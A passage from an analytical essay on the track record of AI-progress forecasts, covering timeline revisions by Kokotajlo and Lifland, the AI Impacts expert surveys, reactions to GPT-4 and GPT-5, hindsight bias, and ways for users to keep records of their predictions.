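Todd's biggest miss was in mathematics. He gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems by December 2027. It did so in September 2026, a surprisal of 3.8 bits. He had expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few to predict that AI would make such progress in mathematics, a forecast Gary Marcus dismissed as "pure fantasy".

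By Todd's count, three of his formal forecasts fell within his stated ranges and two were much too low. If the ranges were meant to hold 90% of the time, a calibrated forecaster would miss two or more out of five about 8% of the time, or about a quarter of the time if they were 80% ranges. His looser predictions from March 2025 were also mixed, with about three on track and three or four too slow. "Almost everyone underestimated it" is a fair summary of the mathematics and programming scores, but Todd's own record is less one-sided.

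### What the choice of questions does

Todd scored many of these forecasts before their deadlines, which favours his conclusion. When a quantity is rising, early scoring can identify underestimates but not overestimates. If revenue passes $100 billion in July, a forecast of $90 billion by December is clearly too low, but a forecast of $200 billion could still prove right. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies can't yet be marked wrong either.

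The results also depend on the subjects chosen. Most of his large misses concern mathematics, programming and sales. He says that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. The same people would have looked much more accurate on a list with as many questions about the wider economy as about benchmarks.

An analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, examined a Metaculus tournament in which forecasters competed for money to predict AI progress. They underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power, the number of research papers and, to a smaller extent, economic indicators. Whether they seemed too cautious or too excited therefore depended on which questions the organisers asked.

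None of this explains away the benchmark errors. The organisers of Steinhardt's contest, the persuasion tournament and LEAP all fixed their questions in advance, and forecasters in all three underestimated progress in mathematics. But Todd's headline is too broad. People have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve at problems with checkable answers, especially mathematics. There is no similar record of underestimates for its effects on the economy or public opinion, except for revenue, where the scored forecasts cover only two years.

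### One pace for a whole scenario

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a single detailed scenario with figures for benchmarks, revenue, computing power and the speed of research. The project grades it by comparing the pace of actual progress with the pace in the scenario. It first estimated that progress was moving at about 65% of the predicted speed, and by August 2026 its estimate had risen to 70–90%.

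The number depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 58–66% when they averaged over categories of prediction, but a mean of 75% and a median of 84% when they counted each prediction separately. For the August figure, they also dropped some expired predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. Dropping these may explain part of the rise from 65%.

An average can also hide the measures that matter most to the scenario. Second Thoughts objected that uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up AI research, had reached only 17% of its predicted level, and that benchmark scores and data-centre construction were raising the average. The AI Futures Project replied that revenue, which had been at 80% of its predicted level, had since overtaken the scenario. The scenario has the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Anthropic was earning about $65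 billion.

Then in November the group interpreted METR's assessment of Anthropic to mean that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. A measure rarely goes from a small fraction of its predicted level to ahead of schedule within a year. Some of that change probably reflects real acceleration, but much of it must come from the difficulty of measuring uplift. The group itself had lowered its estimate of the starting level after publication.

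### Whether forecasters overreact or underreact

Few people have published as many dated revisions to their forecasts as Kokotajlo and Lifland. The table shows their median forecasts for when AI will match top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. Most of the dates come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The earliest entries are rough reconstructions from other statements. The April 2026 row is calculated from the shift of about a year and a half that Kokotajlo and colleagues reported.

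| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Turn of 2024–25 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

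Lifland seems to have updated his forecasts too slowly. In July 2022, after seeing the MATH and MMLU results, he wrote that he had badly underestimated progress, and he moved his median ten years earlier, to 2050. Over the next three years he moved it another 19 years. Including the updates of August and November 2026, he has revised his date about ten times and changed direction only twice. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, there would be two or fewer changes of direction about 9% of the time. People who underreact tend to revise in the same direction many times in a row, because each revision makes only part of the adjustment needed.

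That is only a hint, because conservation of expected evidence applies to probabilities, not median dates. New evidence also kept arriving during those years, and Lifland can't recall exactly why he made some of the changes.

Kokotajlo's record is harder to judge. He made one large change in 2020, moving his forecast from 2050 to 2030, and has stayed between 2027 and the end of 2030 since. If such AI arrives in the next few years, that change will look like excellent judgement. But during 2025 he moved from 2027 almost to 2031, and within another year he was back near where he began. One such reversal is only weak evidence of overreaction.

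Not all the reasons they give concern new results. In 2025, Lifland lengthened his forecast partly because of corrections to his group's model and partly because of evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he thought necessary for fully automated coding from three years to one, citing how impressive he found Claude Opus 4.6. If the horizon doubles every four months, as he estimated, it would take a little over six months to grow from one year to three on a plain exponential trend. So perhaps a third of that spring's revision came from his impression of a single model.

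Other forecasters moved the same way at about the same time. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* tracks people who have published at least two forecasts. In 2023 and 2024, most moved their dates earlier. In 2025, everyone who revised their forecast except Todd moved it later, and everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. The chart mixes different definitions of AGI and rounds the dates, so it shows the direction of the revisions more reliably than their size. Forecasters reacting to the same news would produce this pattern, but so would forecasters reacting to one another, and in that case a unanimous shift is weaker evidence than it appears.

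The November 2026 revision is the most severe test so far. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported little change. Kokotajlo's 80% range for fully automated coding ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. Less than three months later, the authors inferred from METR's assessment that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Even under Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive of the three, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%, so the surprisal was at least 4.6 bits. All the authors now expect AI to replace the best human AI researchers during 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of this happening by the end of 2028.

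Whether this was too much depends on how far they should trust METR's estimate and their own earlier odds. Suppose METR would arrive at such a figure half the time if the speed-up were that large, and a tenth of the time if it were smaller. Someone who had given a speed-up that large a 4% chance should then raise it only to 17%, and would still think METR's figure was probably too high. Someone who had started at 15% should rise to 47%. The authors evidently decided that their August model had been overconfident. They looked for the flaw in it but hadn't reached a firm conclusion when they published.

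Lifland and colleagues have a reasonable defence, because they tried several methods and most gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. One method extended the recent pace in a straight line, with no further acceleration from AI, and still put the milestone no later than the end of 2027. But several of the methods use Anthropic's data about itself, including staff estimates of their own productivity, so the agreement between them is weaker support than it seems. Lifland and colleagues also wanted to publish quickly and warned of possible errors.

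Augenblick and Rabin's test of excess movement can't show that their forecasts moved too much either, since even a jump from 50% to 90% counts as only 0.16 of movement, and the test allows 0.25 on average. The group now publishes full probability distributions alongside its medians, so anyone will be able to apply the test to a long series of its forecasts once the milestones are reached or the deadlines pass.

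## Expert surveys and reported surprise

In the summer of 2022, AI researchers answering a survey expected AI to take between four and ten years to reach five milestones. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released less than four months after the survey closed, reached all five. The survey recorded the researchers' forecasts in advance, so we know how wrong they were. Most people who say a model surprised them have no record of what they expected, and their reactions can be misleading. The public was amazed by GPT-4 and disappointed by GPT-5, although the two models improved on their predecessors at about the same pace as measured by METR's time horizon.

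### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her team surveyed researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences, asking when AI would be able to do various things. They ran the survey in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the first survey, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes the other two. The last two columns show the year by which the combined answers give a 50% chance that machines could do every task, or every job, better and more cheaply than people.

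| Survey | Replies | Response rate | All tasks | All jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. In October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon".

Low response rates would matter most if people with strong views were more likely to reply. The invitations didn't mention AI risk, and about 95% of those who answered at least one question in 2023 finished the survey, so few people can have quit because they objected to the questions. AI Impacts concedes that AI safety researchers were probably more likely to take part, but they were a small share of respondents.

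The researchers' forecast date for AI being able to do all tasks barely changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in about 15 months. Chance probably doesn't explain the shift. Neither does the larger sample, because researchers from the conferences added in 2023 held similar views to the rest. The obvious cause is the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 during those 15 months.

Expected dates for particular tasks seem to have moved by far fewer years, but the time remaining shrank by a similar proportion. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and the average change was one year. A task expected in 2028 in the 2022 survey and in 2027 in the 2023 survey went from six years away to four, a cut of a third. The date for all tasks went from 38 years away to 24, a cut of 37%.

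Another weakness of comparing surveys is that different people answered them. Only about 6% of the 2022 respondents had also taken part in 2016. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) went back to the 2016 respondents in 2019 and matched 49 of them to their old answers. Their combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076, although a change that size could be chance in so small a group. Researchers contacted for the first time in 2019 gave almost the same date as the full 2016 sample, even though they expected much faster progress in language. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel by 2034, compared with 2059 in the 2016 answers.

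### Grading the milestones

In *Through a Glass Darkly* (June 2023), Scott Alexander graded the 2016 and 2022 answers on 32 milestones. The 2016 answers looked excellent. By his count, six milestones came earlier than the median prediction and six later, though the dates in his table give eight late ones if a miss of half a year counts. Researchers had given an even chance that AI would write a good high-school history essay by 2023, and Alexander judged that it did so that year. The only result outside their 90% ranges was that AI had still not beaten the best human players of the video game Angry Birds.

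Nine milestones came earlier than researchers had predicted in the 2022 survey, and none came later. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of being reached so soon.

The count of nine early milestones and no late ones makes the forecasts look worse than they were. The earliest median date that the 2022 respondents gave for any milestone was 2024, so none could have been late by June 2023. The nine early results also weren't independent. AI had reached three of the milestones before the survey began, ChatGPT accounts for another five, and the ninth was the history essay. The researchers made perhaps two big mistakes. They didn't know what AI could already do, and they didn't foresee ChatGPT.

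Experts surveyed in 2022 made bad forecasting mistakes. They expected AI to beat leading poker players in 2027, but a program called Pluribus had already done so in 2019. Some may have assumed that the survey wouldn't include a milestone that had already been reached, and so thought the question meant something harder. That wouldn't explain their mistakes on the five milestones that ChatGPT reached, because no system had reached those when they answered.

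The researchers were also poor at guessing which tasks AI would master first. Alexander puts the correlation between the expected and actual order at 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

He suspects that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever the date. If everyone did this, a milestone predicted for 2026 in the 2016 survey would move to 2032 in the 2022 survey, whereas it would stay at 2026 if everyone kept their original dates. The median milestone slipped by three years, halfway between these two cases. Some slippage is rational, since people who expected laundry-folding robots in 2021 had to choose a later date once 2021 had passed. But his explanation would account for why the same kind of expert could forecast well in one survey and badly in the next. In both, they put moderately hard tasks five to ten years away, which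 happened to be about right in 2016.

The 2023 respondents also made a large forecasting error. Of the 39 tasks listed in the preprint of the same paper (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), they expected AI to take longest to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. They gave this an even chance of happening within 27 years, but AI solved one in less than three. They had expected AI to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house ten years before it could solve such a problem.

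### How the wording moves the answers

In the table of survey results, the forecast dates for when machines could do all tasks and all jobs are about 70 years apart in the 2016 and 2023 surveys, and more than 100 years apart in the 2022 survey. A job consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do all or nearly all jobs. Grace and her colleagues don't know why the answers differ so much. People asked about jobs had first considered specific occupations, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have brought obstacles to mind. Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

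A subtler change in how the question is asked also has a large effect on the forecasts. Half of the respondents named the year by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening. The other half gave the probability that it would happen within 10, 20 or 50 years. Anyone with a settled opinion would give consistent answers to both questions. In 2023, respondents who named years gave machines a 50% chance of doing all tasks within 17 years, while the answers of those who gave probabilities implied 34 years. The researchers average the two results because nobody knows which form of the question produces better forecasts.

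Both of those figures are shorter than the 37 years that the two groups together gave in 2022, so the surveys are better evidence that opinion changed than of what date researchers really believe. But a change on one question alone is not very reliable, because between 2016 and 2022 the date for all jobs moved 28 years later while the date for all tasks moved one year earlier.

Turning the answers into a single date also takes judgement. Each respondent gives three points, such as 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. The researchers fit a smooth curve through each person's points and then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps involve choices. The usual curve, for instance, eventually rises to 100%, which misrepresents anyone who thinks the event may never happen. Such choices can matter a lot.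 For the 2016 question about a bestselling novel, the published even-chance dates are 2046, 2049 and 2059, probably because Alexander, Grace's team and Zhang's team summarised the answers differently. As few as 24 people answered some of the milestone questions that year.

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel, which asks the same people new questions about once a month, had a different problem with wording. One question asked what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that a "rapid progress" scenario best matched events. The institute then presented the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out the mistake. Someone certain that a quarter of the panel will choose "rapid" would answer 25%, even if they thought rapid progress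 itself was very unlikely. The institute has since corrected its report.

LEAP is especially useful for showing how individuals change their minds. In spring 2026, it repeated a question from summer 2025 about how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 8 is comparable to electricity. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Benchmark scores had beaten most of the panel's forecasts in the meantime, but three quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer. Either they had already expected large effects by 2040, or they don't think benchmark scores have much bearing on the question.

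In its surveys, AI Impacts also asked researchers whether progress in their own area had been faster in the first or second half of their time working in it. In 2016, 67% said the second half and 10% the first. The figures were 56% and 18% in 2022, and 60% and 17% in 2023. Grace and her colleagues take this as a sign that progress accelerated during their respondents' careers. They may be right, but people usually remember recent work better, and advances from five years ago look small once everyone relies on them. A majority gave the same answer in all three surveys, so the question is little help in finding out when progress sped up.

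### Two reactions from 2023

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist known for the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had been a prominent critic of language models. In a podcast interview in June 2023, he said he had once expected machines to take hundreds of years to come anywhere near the human mind, and that progress had "completely caught me off guard". Asked how soon machines would overtake people, he said part of him thought five years, part of him twenty, and part of him had no idea.

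Hofstadter's alarm is weaker evidence about the pace of AI in 2023 than it sounds, because GPT-4 was only the latest cause of the collapse of a lifelong belief. He traced his first doubts back about 20 years, and mentioned chess, Go and translation programs as well as chatbots. Though alarmed by the models, he didn't fully trust them. The Decoder (2023) quotes his warning that it would be a "deep mistake" to treat such systems as perfectly reliable authorities on the world.

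His most informative remark was that he would never have thought deep thinking could come out of a network in which signals travel in only one direction. One can dispute that description, since a language model feeds each word it writes back into itself, which creates a loop of sorts. But he named the belief that had failed, so others can check whether they share it, which they couldn't do if he had said only that he was amazed.

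Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, describes changing his mind in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, he thought the best systems had largely mastered language, which was "completely unexpected, for me and many others". He had previously thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away. By August 2023 he was 90% confident that it would take between 5 and 20 years.

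Bengio took those two months to absorb what ChatGPT could already do, and TIME reports that adjusting to the implications took him all winter and much of the spring. If the people who know the field best need months, launch-day reactions may be a poor guide to what a model can do. His new estimate also drew on his own research. He had spent more than two years on a way to improve neural networks' reasoning, and he realised that it might supply what the chatbots lacked.

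In an interview with WNYC Studios, he said most researchers had thought the level of ChatGPT and GPT-4 was 10 or 20 years away, and human-level intelligence perhaps 50. The 2022 survey respondents had predicted four to ten years for the five milestones that ChatGPT reached, and 38 years for machines that could do all tasks. The questions aren't identical, but he seems to remember his colleagues as somewhat more sceptical than they were. He was right, though, that ChatGPT came much sooner than they expected.

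Other people who revised their forecasts that winter attributed the change to their own earlier ignorance. One forecaster had built a model that predicted human-level language abilities by 2030 but didn't fully believe it until using ChatGPT. In *Updating my AI timelines*, the forecaster attributes the revision to "my own prior state of ignorance" rather than to major new abilities in GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT. If this was common, much of the surprise in early 2023 came from people learning about progress that had already happened.

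### GPT-4 and GPT-5

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and within weeks prominent researchers called for a pause in AI development. When GPT-5 followed in August 2025, *New Scientist* reported that its "modest gains" suggested a slowdown, and *The New Yorker* ran an article titled "What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?" The table compares the two steps. The figures for growth in time horizon come from Epoch AI, and the scores on HumanEval, a programming test, come from Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*.

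| | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Time between releases | 34 months | 29 months |
| Growth in time horizon | 36-fold | 25-fold |
| Implied doubling time | 6.6 months | 6.2 months |
| HumanEval score | 0% to 67% | 67% to 93.4% |
| Share of errors removed | 67% | 80% |

GPT-5's horizon grew slightly faster per month than GPT-4's had, so the 25-fold growth is not a slowdown given the shorter gap between releases. Both increases fit METR's long-run doubling time of about seven months. GPT-5 also kept up with the faster trend since 2024. According to Bengio and colleagues, the best horizon rose from about 40 minutes in January 2025 to over two hours in August, which means it doubled every four or five months.

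GPT-5's score on Epoch AI's capabilities index was almost exactly on trend, since the highest score among reasoning models rose at the same pace before and after its release.

When Obsolete asked the *New Scientist* journalist which benchmarks he had in mind, he named HumanEval and MMLU. GPT-4 gained 67 percentage points on HumanEval, which left at most 33 for GPT-5 to gain. On the harder SWE-bench Verified, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 scored 2.8% and GPT-5 scored 65%.

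The disappointed users were partly right, though. Most were comparing GPT-5 with the models they had used the week before, and by that standard it was a small step. Some well-informed forecasters agreed. In *GPT-5*, Wildeford found the model in line with the trend on FrontierMath, level with its rivals on science questions and no better than xAI's Grok 4 on the ARC-AGI puzzles. Obsolete argues that o3, a much-improved reasoning model OpenAI had announced the previous December, would have seemed to deserve the name GPT-5. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had raised expectations further by saying that the new model scared him.

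GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year, as *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports, and the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed hands 17 times after GPT-4 lost it, and the typical leader lasted about seven weeks. At 15 points a year, the index rises by only 2 points in seven weeks, so people who try every new leader see many small improvements.

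Many of GPT-4's first users were also new to language models and knew only the first version of ChatGPT. Its underlying model was almost a year behind the state of the art when ChatGPT launched, so users who switched to GPT-4 experienced more than a year of progress in a few months.

The record on the index hardly moved in the year after GPT-4, so the shock at that model was a poor guide to how fast AI would progress that year. Disappointment with GPT-5 later led some people, including some in Washington, to conclude wrongly that progress was slowing. Two days after the release, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong".

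### Surprise at other people's surprise

METR's finding in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before surprised many people who follow AI professionally. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he had expected the result, but was surprised "so many found this surprising, including METR". The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, but six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5. Mowshowitz concluded that anyone who now had to change their mind a lot had made a mistake earlier.

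A company's claim about itself and an outside group's check on it are separate pieces of evidence, and people can reasonably disagree about how far to trust the company. If METR's finding was five times as likely when the speed-up was real as when it wasn't, someone who believed Anthropic and was already 85% sure of the speed-up should rise to 97%, and a sceptic at 30% should rise to 68%. The sceptic's revision is larger only because he trusted Anthropic's claim less to begin with.

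Mowshowitz's argument is stronger when applied to people who had never considered Anthropic's figures. But his own lack of surprise is hard to check, because he describes large revisions he had already made without giving the number he would have predicted for METR's result. Greenblatt's reaction is more useful because he gave a range, and others can see how far too low it was.

### Why memory and daily use mislead

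In the 1970s the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that knowing an outcome changes people's view of how likely it was. He gave people accounts of little-known historical events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them the outcome. Those who were told judged that outcome more likely than those who weren't, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. In another study, he and Ruth Beyth asked students to predict what would happen on President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union. The students later tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to the things that happened.

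Because of hindsight bias, someone who thought in 2021 that AI would not write decent essays before 2030 may sincerely remember expecting it sooner. The bias makes past progress look more predictable than it was and makes people too confident about their next forecast. People could also misremember in the other direction and exaggerate how wrong they were, since that makes a better story about changing their minds. Bengio's recollection of his colleagues' scepticism may be a mild case of this.

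People also get used to new abilities quickly, and a user whose standards rise as fast as the models improve will feel that nothing is happening. In January 2025, Bengio and colleagues treated reasoning models as a recent development with uncertain implications. By October they called these models "background infrastructure" that millions of people used every day. The best measured case is Chatbot Arena, where voters became harder to please while the models improved.

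Even people who use AI all day can misjudge how it affects their work. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source programmers, who did some of their tasks with AI tools and some without. They felt that the tools had made them faster, but they had actually been slower. They may have mistaken ease for speed, since waiting for an AI to write code can feel easier than writing it.

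The slowdown finding is out of date. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that newer models make programmers materially faster, and that METR's follow-up study probably understates the speedup. Some programmers refused to join the study, or withheld tasks they expected AI to help with, because they didn't want to risk working without it. Others now run several AI agents at once, so the time from the start to the end of a task no longer measures the work it took. METR no longer considers the original method reliable and is looking for others, such as analysing transcripts of coding sessions.

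The trial is still a reason to distrust users' feelings of productivity, but it doesn't discredit everything they notice. To judge whether a tool saved 20 minutes, users have to guess how long the work would have taken without it. They don't have to make such a guess when they give the same bug to a new model and its predecessor and see that only the new one can fix it.

### Keeping better records

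The easiest way for regular users of these models to avoid some of these errors is to write down a prediction before trying a new one. The prediction needs a task, a date and a probability, such as a 70% chance that the next model will solve at least 12 of 20 given problems on the first attempt, because "I think it will be better" is almost impossible to get wrong. It should also include some things the model is expected to fail at, since otherwise nobody can tell from the record whether the person expects too much.

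On 20 April 2026, when the best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, LEAP opened a survey asking its expert panel to predict the best at the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced before the survey opened. Like the researchers of 2022, the panel was partly trying to predict something that already existed. Without written forecasts, the experts could easily have remembered expecting roughly this much progress by May.

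Some evidence suggests that keeping records improves later forecasts. Steinhardt's second round of predictions was much better than his first, and Todd found specific errors in his own predictions by reviewing them. Neither case is an experiment, and both men also had an extra year of information. Epoch AI notes that AI Digest repeated its forecasting survey for 2026, which people can use as a ready-made list of questions.

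A second precaution is to keep a private set of test tasks, ideally from one's own work, with answers that are easy to check. Developers can't train on tasks they have never seen. The tasks should range from easy to well beyond current models, or models will solve nearly all of them within a few releases. A task typed into a commercial chatbot may not stay private, since some companies train on conversations unless the user opts out.

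Results from small sets of tasks are noisy. Suppose a new model solves four tasks that the old one failed, and fails one that the old one solved. If the two models were equally good, a result at least that favourable to the new one would occur by luck 19% of the time. With eight gains and one loss, the figure is 2%. A dozen tasks can therefore reveal a big improvement but not a modest one. Running each task several times helps distinguish lucky answers from reliable ability.

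Old prompts are useful even when they have no correct answer, as long as the user saved the old replies. The company may since have changed or withdrawn the model that wrote them. Comparing old and new replies side by side, in random order and without model names, keeps rising standards from affecting the judgment, as in Kamath and colleagues' study of generated images. Nobody seems to have tested whether this makes individual users better judges of AI progress. But it takes only a few minutes per release, and it lets someone who found GPT-5 disappointing compare it with what GPT-4 actually wrote.
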